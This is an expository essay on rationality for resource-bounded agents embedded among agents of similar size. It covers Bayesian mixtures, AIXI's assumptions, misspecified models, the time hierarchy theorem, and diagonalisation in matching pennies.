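# Resource-bounded agents among agents of comparable size: where unbounded-compute models of rationality fail

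## The idealised agent and the assumptions it needs

A resource-bounded agent has limited memory and a limited number of computing steps for each decision. For example, two such agents might be programs on identical machines playing matching pennies. Each program puts down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. One program wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each has the other's source code and, say, a million steps of computation before it has to move. A program that could predict its opponent's move would win every round, and the obvious way to predict it is to run the opponent's code. But that code may also take a million steps, which leaves no time to act on the result, and many of those steps may go into predicting what the program running the simulation will do.

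Economists, statisticians and computer scientists mostly describe a rational agent as one that assigns a probability to every way the world might be, revises those probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. This description ignores the time and memory that such reasoning requires. The omission does little harm when the world is small compared with the agent, as when a laptop plays noughts and crosses. It does more harm for an embedded agent, which is part of the environment it reasons about and therefore smaller than that environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, or of every environment it might be in, and think through every course of action, while an embedded agent can do none of this in any straightforward way. The problem is worst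 when the environment contains other agents of comparable size, meaning that their memory and computing steps are close enough to the agent's own that neither can simulate the other in full and still have time to act.

Game theorists ran into the problem in the 1990s, when they asked whether players could learn one another's strategies from experience. Computer scientists ran into it again after 2000, when they tried to define an ideal learning agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, studied it under the name "embedded agency".

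### Beliefs, updates and choices

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible environments before the agent has observed anything. The environments with positive prior probability form its hypothesis class. After each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

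Suppose the matcher considers just three kinds of opponent: one that always plays heads (prior 1/4), one that alternates, beginning with heads (1/4), and one that tosses a fair coin (1/2). It sees heads, tails, heads. The tails rules out the opponent that always plays heads. This run has probability 1 if the opponent alternates and 1/8 if it tosses a coin. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/4 and 1/16, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.8 for the alternator and 0.2 for the coin-tosser. The matcher's probability of tails in the fourth round is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, playing tails has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and playing heads −0.8, so an expected-utility maximiser plays tails.

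The forecast of 0.9 comes from the whole class at once, each hypothesis counting by its weight. Written for a whole sequence of observations $x$, this is the Bayesian mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

Here $\nu$ runs over the hypotheses, $w(\nu)$ is the prior of each, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the sequence $x$. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), ties this material together and sets out the guarantees that follow. The main one takes only a few lines to derive.

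Score a forecaster by log loss: whenever something happens, charge it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given to that event. An event forecast at 1/2 costs one bit, an event forecast at 1/4 costs two, and a certainty costs nothing. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the charges over the whole of $x$ add up to $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$. None of the terms in the mixture is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single one of them, which gives $\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$. Taking logarithms,

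$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The left side is the total loss of the mixture, and the first term on the right is the total loss of the hypothesis. The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds that of any hypothesis by more than $\log_2(1/w)$. For a hypothesis with a prior of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits over the entire run, however long it is. In the pennies example, the alternator had a prior of 1/4, so the limit is 2 bits, and the matcher's excess loss after three rounds is about 1.68 bits.

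If the hypothesis is deterministic and true, the same reasoning limits the number of mistakes, as Leike shows. If the agent always guesses the symbol it considers more likely, a wrong guess means that it gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so $\xi(x)$ falls by at least half. But $\xi(x)$ can never fall below the hypothesis's prior $w$, so a prior of $2^{-20}$ allows at most twenty wrong guesses in total.

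The derivation of the log-loss bound does not require any hypothesis to be true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest reading the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. Whatever happens in the world, the agent ends up not much worse than the best expert, but the best expert may be bad. Leike repeats a 2006 example from Shane Legg, which constructs, for any predictor of binary sequences, a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor rates less likely. The predictor then assigns the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2 at every step, although someone who knew the rule would make no mistakes. A mismatcher that could run the matcher's forecasting code would play this sequence.

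The realizability assumption, that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, rules out such cases. Game theorists use a form of it, called the grain of truth, that applies to the other players' strategies.

### AIXI

The choice of hypothesis class is still open. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight. Marcus Hutter built on that proposal in 2000 to define AIXI, an agent that maximises expected reward under a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable environments. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

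Time runs in steps. At step $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, and this goes on until a final step $m$. AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. Each of these programs has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This weight is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit,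 so each extra bit halves it.

Bayesian updating goes on inside this sum without any separate rule. For the steps before $k$ the formula uses the actions, observations and rewards that really occurred, and a program that would have printed anything else drops out. (The weights that remain do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply the score of every action by the same number and leave the choice as it was.)

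The bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. The sums and maxima in front of it alternate. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum over $a$ picks the best reply to each possibility. The $\arg\max$ on the far left returns the action that scores highest.

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the planning horizon. With two actions and two possible responses at each step, ten steps give $4^{10}$ futures, a little over a million. For each future, the last sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no algorithm can tell those from the rest. AIXI is incomputable, and Leike showed that it is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can produce guesses that converge on its choices, even if the program never has to indicate how close it is. An agent that only has to come within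 a small margin of the best expected reward is limit-computable.

### What AIXI takes for granted

Three assumptions matter most when other agents are present: the idealised agent is outside its environment, its hypothesis class includes that environment, and it has unlimited computation.

Hutter's definition treats the agent and its environment as two separate Turing machines. They share one tape for actions and one for perceptions, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Leike calls this the dualistic model. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but says it is often false, because real agents are inside the environment, which computes them. The assumption of private tapes also fails when two players of matching pennies can read each other's source code.

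Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the class, looks mild by comparison. Leike argues that it is a weak assumption if the class contains every computable environment, and he sees no evidence in current physics that the universe is incomputable. The 20-bit guarantee concerns predictions, though, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all additionally require realizability.

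Hutter assumes unlimited computational resources from the outset and remarks that this does not make the problem trivial. Optimal chess becomes trivial, but driving a car does not, because nobody has stated precisely what is to be solved. An agent with unlimited computation is also logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* treats this assumption as central to classical Bayesian rationality.

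The assumptions conflict once the environment contains a second agent of the same kind. AIXI is incomputable, and its hypothesis class contains only computable environments (strictly, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), so an environment that contains another AIXI is not in the class. Leike describes this as an asymmetry that places AIXI above its environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that an analysis that relies on realizability no longer applies.

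### Two games and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists could never make the agent larger than its world, because each player's world contains the other players. Their ideal is an equilibrium between strategies, and two small games are enough to introduce it. In both tables the row player's payoff comes first. This is matching pennies:

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
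| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, since the loser in each cell would do better by turning their coin over, so the players have to randomise. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability $p$, the matcher earns $2p - 1$ on average by playing heads and $1 - 2p$ by playing tails. One of these is better for the matcher unless $p$ is 1/2. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than epsilon by switching. If the matcher plays heads half the time and the mismatcher plays heads with probability 0.51, the matcher could gain 0.02 by always playing heads, so the pair is in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of 0.02.

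In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect:

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. This argument varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed, which becomes doubtful when the players are two copies of one program with the same inputs. Their moves always match, so neither can score 3 or 0. Demski and Garrabrant use this twin version to show what can happen when an agent is small enough for its environment to contain a copy of it.

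In an equilibrium, every player can consistently be right about every other. But, as MIRI objects, this is because the players are given knowledge of what the world looks like. The definition takes the strategies as given and doesn't explain how an agent would learn them, which AIXI was supposed to explain.

### Whether bounded agents approximate the ideal

Critics in this debate object to more than AIXI's intractability. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that an abstract model is intractable, and a theorist who replies that no one meant to run it and that the point is to understand something that also matters for models one can run. They side with the theorist. Their objection is that AIXI succeeds by exact Bayesian updating over a class that includes the world, so it can only help explain the part of realistic agency that amounts to doing roughly the same thing. They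 hold that embedded agents also face problems "different in kind from that problem", such as reasoning about a world that contains their own reasoning.

On the opposing view, an uncomputable ideal is a standard that real agents approach as they improve. Hutter offers AIXI as a mathematical definition of the goal of artificial intelligence, and adds a bounded relative, AIXItl, which he argues is superior to any other agent with a program of at most $l$ bits and at most $t$ steps per decision. Leike takes AIXI as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", an abstraction from a working agent that leaves out the details of learning and approximation. His limit-computable near-optimal agent supports this view, since it shows that finite computation can at least gradually approach something close to the ideal.

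The ideal holds up well as a standard for forecasting, because the choice of universal machine changes Solomonoff's prediction bounds only by a constant. It is shakier as a standard for action, as work within the AIXI tradition has shown. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Coming closer to AIXI is therefore not obviously an improvement until the universal machine is specified. More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to state the alleged failures of embedded AIXI precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant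 that predicts its own actions along with its perceptions. They also assess how much progress such variants have made towards a theory of embedded agency. Both sides now take the failures seriously, which considerably narrows the dispute to whether a modified AIXI can repair them or a theory of embedded agents needs new foundations.

Agents of comparable size are a hard case for the approximation view. AIXItl needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per decision. To beat every rival with a 100-bit program, about the length of a dozen typed characters, it would need roughly $10^{30}$ times as many computing steps as any of those rivals has. An agent approaches AIXI as its computing power grows while its environment stays fixed. But if the two programs playing matching pennies each get a thousand times as many steps and use them, each one's environment takes a thousand times as many steps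 to run, and neither is any closer to running the other in time.

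## When a world is too large for an agent to model

MIRI summarizes the difficulty for an agent inside its environment as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The argument is that a fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself. This is right if "big" refers to storage, because a memory cannot record every possible state of a world that contains that memory and more. But an agent can hold an exact and complete specification of a world in which it takes part, so the argument is wrong about the length of a description. It is generally right about running time, although some worlds have shortcuts.

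### Storage

A memory of $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible states. If the world consists of this memory and $k$ other bits that can vary independently of it, the world has $2^{m+k}$ possible states. An exact record would need a different memory state for each state of the world, but each memory state has to represent $2^k$ of them on average. Even one bit outside the memory therefore makes an exact record impossible.

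If each of the two programs playing matching pennies has a million bits of memory, their world has at least two million bits, and the matcher has only a million in which to record it. Recording the mismatcher's memory alone would take every bit the matcher has, including the bits that hold its program.

The counting argument applies to a memory that must be able to record any state the world might be in. Particular states can be much easier to record. If the two players are copies of one program and have had the same inputs, their memories match bit for bit, so each is a perfect record of the other. A blank memory is also easy to specify, however large it is. In such cases, the difficulty depends on the length of the state's shortest description, which can be far shorter than the state itself.

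### Description

A description of a world can consist of its starting state and the rules by which it changes. For the pennies match, the description contains the two players' programs, a referee program that collects the moves, and a note that the rest of the memory starts blank. If the matcher's program is 100,000 bits long, the mismatcher's 40,000 and the referee's 5,000, the description takes about 145,000 bits, which fits in the matcher's memory with room for several more descriptions of that size.

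There seems to be a regress here. The description includes the matcher's program, and if that program contains the description, then the description must contain itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which he proved in 1938, shows how to avoid this. Take any program $Q$ with two inputs, $p$ and $y$. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ such that

$$e(y) = Q(e, y)$$

for every $y$. A programmer can therefore write $Q$ as if someone were going to supply the finished program's own text as $p$, and the theorem provides a program that behaves in exactly this way without anyone supplying it.

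The construction starts with a template that has a gap in it and fills the gap with a quotation of the template. The result is the finished program. When it runs, it fills the gap in the quoted template with a quotation of that template, which produces the program's own complete text. There is no infinite regress because the quotation contains only the template, not the finished program. Including the quotation only about doubles the length, so a template of 50,000 bits gives a program of about 100,000 bits. The simplest case is a quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own source code.

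The matcher can build an exact description of the world it is in by reconstructing its own text and combining it with the referee and the mismatcher's text, which it has as an input.

A commenter on a web forum made a similar objection to the claim that an agent must be smaller than its world. Suppose two programs, A and A′, have different texts but always behave the same way, and the world is a program W(A′) that contains A′. A′ cannot contain the text of W(A′), but A can, and then the agent's text is longer than the world's. A may still have to work out that it is equivalent to A′ before it can tell what its own actions lead to. The commenter concluded that self-reference does not require non-realizability, meaning a true environment outside the hypothesis class, and that researchers could probably study all the puzzles of embedded agents in worlds that are finite programs. A participant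 in the same discussion accepted that a model can contain itself but said the difficulty lies in the computation needed to unfold it. An agent too small to expand the whole model has to ask which questions about the model it can answer, and how fast.

Demski and Garrabrant concede most of this. In their account for MIRI, an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. They add that this is not what knowing something normally means for a Bayesian, who is logically omniscient. Given this concession, the argument depends mainly on computing time.

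### Running time

An agent that has a description of a world can sometimes predict its future without simulating every step. If a world only adds one to a counter at each step, an agent can immediately tell what the counter will show after a billion steps. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without following the Moon through every second in between. But the time hierarchy theorem implies that no agent, however clever, can always find such a shortcut.

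The theorem compares two time limits, $r(n)$ and $t(n)$, where $n$ is the length of the input. A machine must be able to count out each limit for itself as it runs. If $r(n)\log r(n)$ becomes negligible compared with $t(n)$ as $n$ grows, then some yes-or-no questions have a program that answers them in time proportional to $t(n)$ but none that answers them in time proportional to $r(n)$. The condition holds, for example, when $r(n) = n^2$ and $t(n) = n^3$.

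The proof, which the University of Washington's *lecture 5* sets out, constructs such a question. The input $x$ is itself the text of a program, and the answer is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } x \text{, run on its own text, outputs } 0 \text{ within } t(n) \text{ steps of the simulator} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program can compute $f$ in time proportional to $t(n)$ by simulating $x$ for the permitted number of steps and then giving the opposite answer. Suppose a faster program, $\beta$, also computes $f$, in time proportional to $r(n)$. Simulating $\beta$ takes a constant times $r(n)\log r(n)$ steps, which is less than $t(n)$ for long inputs. Adding comments to $\beta$ can make its text long enough for the simulation of $\beta$ on that text to finish in time. The right answer is then the opposite of whatever $\beta$ outputs, so $\beta$ is wrong about its own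 text, and no such program exists. Predicting a program and then doing the opposite is called diagonalisation, and an opponent in a game can do it too.

The function $f$ can define a world that, in each round, takes the next text $x$ in alphabetical order, computes $f(x)$, and shows heads for 1 and tails for 0. Its rules would fit on a page, and an agent could know them exactly. But no program with substantially less time than the world takes can predict every round correctly. The theorem guarantees infinitely many mistakes, though not that mistakes are common, and it does not rule out shortcuts in particular worlds. It shows that an exact description of a world does not, in general, let an agent predict that world faster than it runs.

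According to Boston University lecture notes, the same proof works for memory, and it gives a finer hierarchy because simulating a program increases memory use by only a constant factor. An agent whose working memory is much smaller than the world's therefore cannot, in general, compute what the world will do, even with unlimited time. This is true even if the world has a short description, because the calculation may have to pass through states that are too large for the agent to store.

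The world also keeps changing while an agent inside it computes. Suppose the agent needs ten steps of the world to simulate one. After a million steps, its simulation has reached step 100,000, where the simulated agent is running a simulation that has reached step 10,000. This involves no contradiction, and the model is exact if it fits in the agent's memory. But it covers only steps that have already happened, so the agent can't use it to forecast.

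A Bayesian agent does not know how to revise a hypothesis's weight if it cannot calculate in time what probability the hypothesis assigned to the latest observation. In practice, it has to work with hypotheses that it can run in the time available. If the matcher can spend a thousand steps on each model of its opponent, an opponent whose computation takes a million steps and has no shortcut is outside its hypothesis class, even if the matcher has the opponent's code.

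### When the truth is outside the hypothesis class

A coin is enough to show what can go wrong. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/4 and that heads has probability 3/4, and gives each a prior of 1/2. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ratio of the two posterior probabilities is

$$\frac{P(3/4 \mid \text{tosses})}{P(1/4 \mid \text{tosses})} = \frac{(3/4)^h\,(1/4)^t}{(1/4)^h\,(3/4)^t} = 3^{\,h-t}$$

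The agent's posterior depends only on the lead of heads over tails. The agent gives the 3/4 hypothesis a probability of 0.75 with a lead of one, 0.9 with a lead of two, and 0.996 with a lead of five. Each toss of a fair coin moves the lead up or down by one with equal chances, so the lead is a random walk. After 10,000 tosses its average size is about 80, which corresponds to odds of roughly $10^{38}$ to one. The chance that the agent is still in doubt, with a posterior between 0.1 and 0.9, is about 2.4%.

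With probability 1, a random walk of this kind visits every integer infinitely often. The agent's posterior therefore never settles, and keeps swinging between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails. The swings are slow because the average time to return to zero is infinite.

The agent's forecast is perfect at first and gets worse as it learns. Its two hypotheses start with equal weight, so its probability of heads is the average of 1/4 and 3/4, which is 1/2. Once it is nearly sure of one hypothesis, its probability of heads is near 1/4 or near 3/4, but in both cases heads still comes up half the time.

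The loss bound from the previous section still holds. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, so the agent's total log loss exceeds the better hypothesis's by at most one bit. But even the better hypothesis predicts poorly. If exactly 5,000 of 10,000 tosses are heads, both hypotheses and the agent have each lost about 12,075 bits, while someone who knew that the coin was fair would have lost 10,000. This gap keeps growing by about a fifth of a bit per toss, however much data the agent sees.

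The bound can be even less useful against an opponent. Suppose the matcher reasons with these two hypotheses, plays whichever side it thinks more likely, and plays heads when it is undecided. The mismatcher plays tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. In the first round the matcher is undecided, plays heads and loses. It now leans towards tails, plays tails and loses to heads, which brings it back to even odds. The cycle repeats, so the matcher loses every round. Yet after every second round its total log loss equals that of each hypothesis, so by the standard of the bound it is doing as well as it could. A player that always chose heads would have won half the rounds against the same sequence.

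Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses an agent who is convinced that a fair coin is biased one way or the other, and regards the tendency to confirm a false model as an unattractive feature of the Bayesian approach to science. The note *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), which traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Berk, describes a posterior that concentrates entirely on one of two equally good models, each with probability one half. This is the posterior at a single late time, but in a long enough run the favoured model changes.

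Hypotheses closer to the truth delay this problem but do not prevent it. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) uses a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.45. An equally wrong rival would give heads a probability of 0.55. Each head in excess of the number of tails then multiplies the odds in the rival's favor by about 1.22 instead of 3, but a lead of 80 heads still gives odds of more than nine million to one.

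Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found the same polarised behaviour when the models are only nearly equally wrong. They suggest that this explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing family trees of species from molecular data had long given suspiciously high probabilities to particular trees. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed in simulations of simple regression problems that a posterior can also move to worse and worse models, with more and more dimensions, as the sample grows. Their models assumed that the noise was equally large for every data point, when in fact it varied.

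MIRI lists further risks of losing realizability, including arbitrarily bad estimates of an average and failure to identify what causes what. None of these is inevitable. In a simple case like the coin, if one available hypothesis is clearly closer to the truth than the others, the posterior converges on it, and the agent may do well with it. The posterior in the coin example oscillates because the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Beliefs about mathematics can oscillate in a similar way. One proposed remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

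### The big world hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, have argued that when a world is too large for an agent to store the best fixed solution, the agent may do better to keep revising a rough one. For example, if a matcher can store only one pattern and its opponent works through a hundred in turn, the matcher should store the current pattern and replace it when the opponent moves to the next. Javed and Sutton set out this view in 2024 as the big world hypothesis.

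In experiments, researchers usually make the world too large for an agent to model by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such caps ad hoc and object that they limit the gains from making the agent larger. They look for a setting in which every agent, whatever its size, is too small simply because it is inside the world.

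Their world is a kind of universal computer spread out in space, made of infinitely many cells that together can simulate any algorithm. Each cell holds a symbol from a finite set, and only finitely many cells are non-blank at any time. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

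An embedded agent is an automaton that this world simulates in a finite group of its cells. Some hold the agent's input, some its output and some its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. The world's ordinary rule carries out both functions, so the agent needs no separate physics.

In their first main result, Lewandowski and colleagues recover the usual separation of agent and environment within this single system. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the surroundings that influence the internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to one interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment whose full state is hidden from the agent. Here the hidden state has infinitely many possible values, while the agent has finitely many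 internal states. The storage argument therefore applies to behaviour too. Without varying input, an agent with 1,024 internal states must repeat itself within 1,024 steps, so there are sequences it can never produce. Each of the agent's steps may also take several steps of the world, which limits how finely it can follow events.

To measure continual adaptation they define a quantity called interactivity. The agent's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs together. Let $P$ be its behaviour so far and $F$ its behaviour over the next $T$ steps, and let $\mathbb{K}$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The interactivity over those $T$ steps is

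$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(F) - \mathbb{K}(F \mid P)$$

The first term is the complexity of the future behaviour on its own, and the second is its complexity given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that tosses coins also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires a complex future that the past makes predictable.

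Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that this measures a capability for adaptive behaviour. However, a program that repeatedly plays a stored recording of 1,000 random bits would score about 1,000 bits after its first pass, and most people would not call that adaptation.

They also argue that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity. They base the upper limit on the reasoning that an agent's behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent that generates it. This step is open to question, since their definition of behaviour includes inputs from outside the agent. They support the lower limit by describing an agent that stores part of its history and uses the rest of its capacity to search through possible futures.

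Shortest programs are uncomputable, so for practical purposes the paper replaces $\mathbb{K}$ with the agent's own prediction errors. The agent freezes one copy of its predictor, lets another go on learning, and scores the difference between their squared errors over the coming steps. According to the paper's "Big World" theorem, an agent that tries to maximise this score is limited by its finite capacity, and if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second part follows almost directly from the definition, because when the predictor stops changing, the two copies make identical errors and the score is zero. The theorem therefore identifies a goal for which learning is always useful, but it doesn't establish whether an agent with some other goal, such as winning at matching pennies, also has to keep learning.

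The experiments use no external environment. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and a neural network turns that action into the next one. A linear predictor learns to forecast the agent's actions. At each step, the network plans ten actions ahead, compares the errors that a frozen version of the predictor and a version that keeps learning make on those actions, and adjusts itself to increase the difference. It therefore scores well by producing actions that the current predictor would get wrong but could learn to predict.

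Lewandowski and colleagues compared two types of network, each with at most four layers. Networks with a standard nonlinear function (ReLU) between the layers could not sustain their interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which lack this function, sustained it by producing something like a wave whose shape kept changing. Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better but fluctuated more.

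The comparison between the two types is tentative. Planning ten steps ahead through four layers amounts to training a network forty layers deep, and according to the paper, the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The tests also provide little evidence about agents of comparable size, because each agent had to predict only itself. In the theory, a second agent can exist as another automaton in the same grid, but the first agent's model treats it as part of the hidden state.

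## Two agents that try to predict each other

A second agent is harder to model than the rest of the world if it is spending its own computing time on modelling the first, because each agent's running time then depends on the other's. Take two programs, A and B, that have each other's source code, and suppose that each chooses its move by running the other in full. Let $T(A)$ and $T(B)$ be the numbers of steps they take. A goes through every step of B and then needs at least one more step to make its own move. B does the same with A, so

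$$T(A) \ge T(B) + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(B) \ge T(A) + 1$$

Together these give $T(A) \ge T(A) + 2$, which no finite number satisfies, so neither program halts. A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, and so on, and no copy reaches a decision.

A deadline makes both programs stop but doesn't give either of them a prediction. Suppose each has a million steps, plays heads if it runs out of time, and simulates at a tenth of full speed, like the agent in the previous section that simulated its own world. The simulated program six levels down has taken one step, and A's simulation has shown only that B was still computing after 100,000 steps. Both programs play heads, and the matcher wins only because the two programmers happened to choose the same default.

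The inequalities apply to programs that simulate each other step by step. A program might have a quicker way to find out what another will do, so the regress does not by itself rule out mutual prediction.

### Scriven's argument and the premise it needs

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are impossible to predict even in principle. His chooser has at least two alternatives, knows all the predictor's data, and can work out what those data imply before having to choose. It also values proving the predictor wrong more than the difference between its best and worst alternatives. The mismatcher in matching pennies fits this description, since it has no preference between heads and tails apart from wanting to play the one the matcher doesn't expect.

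Suppose the data correctly imply that the chooser will take a certain alternative. The chooser can draw the same conclusion from the same data and then take a different alternative, which makes the prediction false. The data must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the chooser can work it out. Scriven thought that a computer could easily play the chooser's part, since the motive is simple to program. He concluded that even a deterministic world need not be predictable in principle.

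Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that the predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor had enough computing time to do the job properly. Scriven's argument also requires the chooser, whom they call the avoider, to have enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Scriven assumed, without saying so, that some pair of time allowances would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

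For example, suppose each party needs ten more steps than the other's whole running time to finish its calculation. A predictor then needs 1,010 steps against an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider needs 1,020 against that predictor. Either party can be given enough steps for any particular opponent, but they can't both have enough for each other, because no two numbers each exceed the other by ten. According to Lewis and Richardson, the sentence "both can do enough calculation" hides this problem because it can mean either that each could outdo any given opponent or that both could finish against each other.

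Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limits, who puts off choosing until the calculation is done. Such an avoider would be unpredictable, but if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If one of them ever finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which they do not accept as possible even in principle.

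They grant Scriven a weaker conclusion, that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict. He compared his claim to Gödel's theorem, but that theorem shows that each formal system of a certain kind has its own unprovable statement, so the comparison fits the weaker conclusion better. For programs with time limits, the weaker conclusion has a short proof.

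### An opponent with slightly more time

Let $P$ be any program that takes a player's source code as input and always predicts, within $T$ steps, whether that player will choose heads or tails. Then there is a player $D$, with slightly more than $T$ steps, whose move $P$ predicts incorrectly.

$D$ begins by writing out its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem from the previous section allows. It runs $P$ on this text and then does the opposite:

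$$D \text{ plays } \begin{cases} \text{tails} & \text{if } P(D) = \text{heads} \\ \text{heads} & \text{if } P(D) = \text{tails} \end{cases}$$

Whatever $P$ forecasts for $D$ is false. If $D$ can run $P$'s code directly on a machine of the same kind, it takes $T + s$ steps, where $s$ covers writing out the text and reversing the answer. If $D$ must interpret the code step by step, it takes longer by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $T$. This is the diagonalisation from the time hierarchy theorem, applied to a single predictor. The proof also covers the cases that the regress left open, because it doesn't depend on how $P$ arrives at its forecast.

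Suppose the matcher makes its forecast in a million steps and then plays it. A mismatcher with 1.1 million steps can simulate the matcher, use the remaining 100,000 steps for its own text and for reversing the answer, and win every round. A matcher with 1.2 million steps can simulate this mismatcher and beat it every round, but a mismatcher with a large enough budget can beat the new matcher in the same way.

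With equal budgets, the mismatcher can run the matcher and reverse the result only if the matcher finishes early. If both have a million steps and the matcher chooses its move after 400,000, the mismatcher has time to do this. A matcher that keeps computing until the deadline is safe, even if the extra steps don't improve its move.

The proof gives only one opponent that defeats $P$. $P$ may still correctly predict many others, including some with far more time. For example, an opponent that does a billion steps of irrelevant arithmetic and then plays heads is easy to predict if $P$ can recognize that the arithmetic is irrelevant. A program with enough time to run any deterministic opponent of a given size to the end, and still act, is guaranteed to predict it correctly without any insight into its code. Without that advantage, there is always some opponent that the program gets wrong.

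In a contest, the two players also cannot both predict each other exactly, however much time they have. If both predicted correctly and acted on their predictions, the matcher would make the coins match and the mismatcher would make them differ, which is impossible. At least one of them must be wrong or fail to act on its prediction in time. Scriven observed that when several players try to predict one chooser, the chooser can be sure of falsifying only one predictor fewer than it has alternatives. For example, if two predictors name different sides of a coin, one of them will be right whichever side the chooser picks.

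### What a coin can do

A player that cannot out-compute its opponent can choose each move by tossing a fair coin. If the mismatcher does this, the matcher wins half the rounds on average, whatever it computes. A coin toss takes hardly any time, so a mismatcher with ten steps of computation can break even on average against a matcher with a million.

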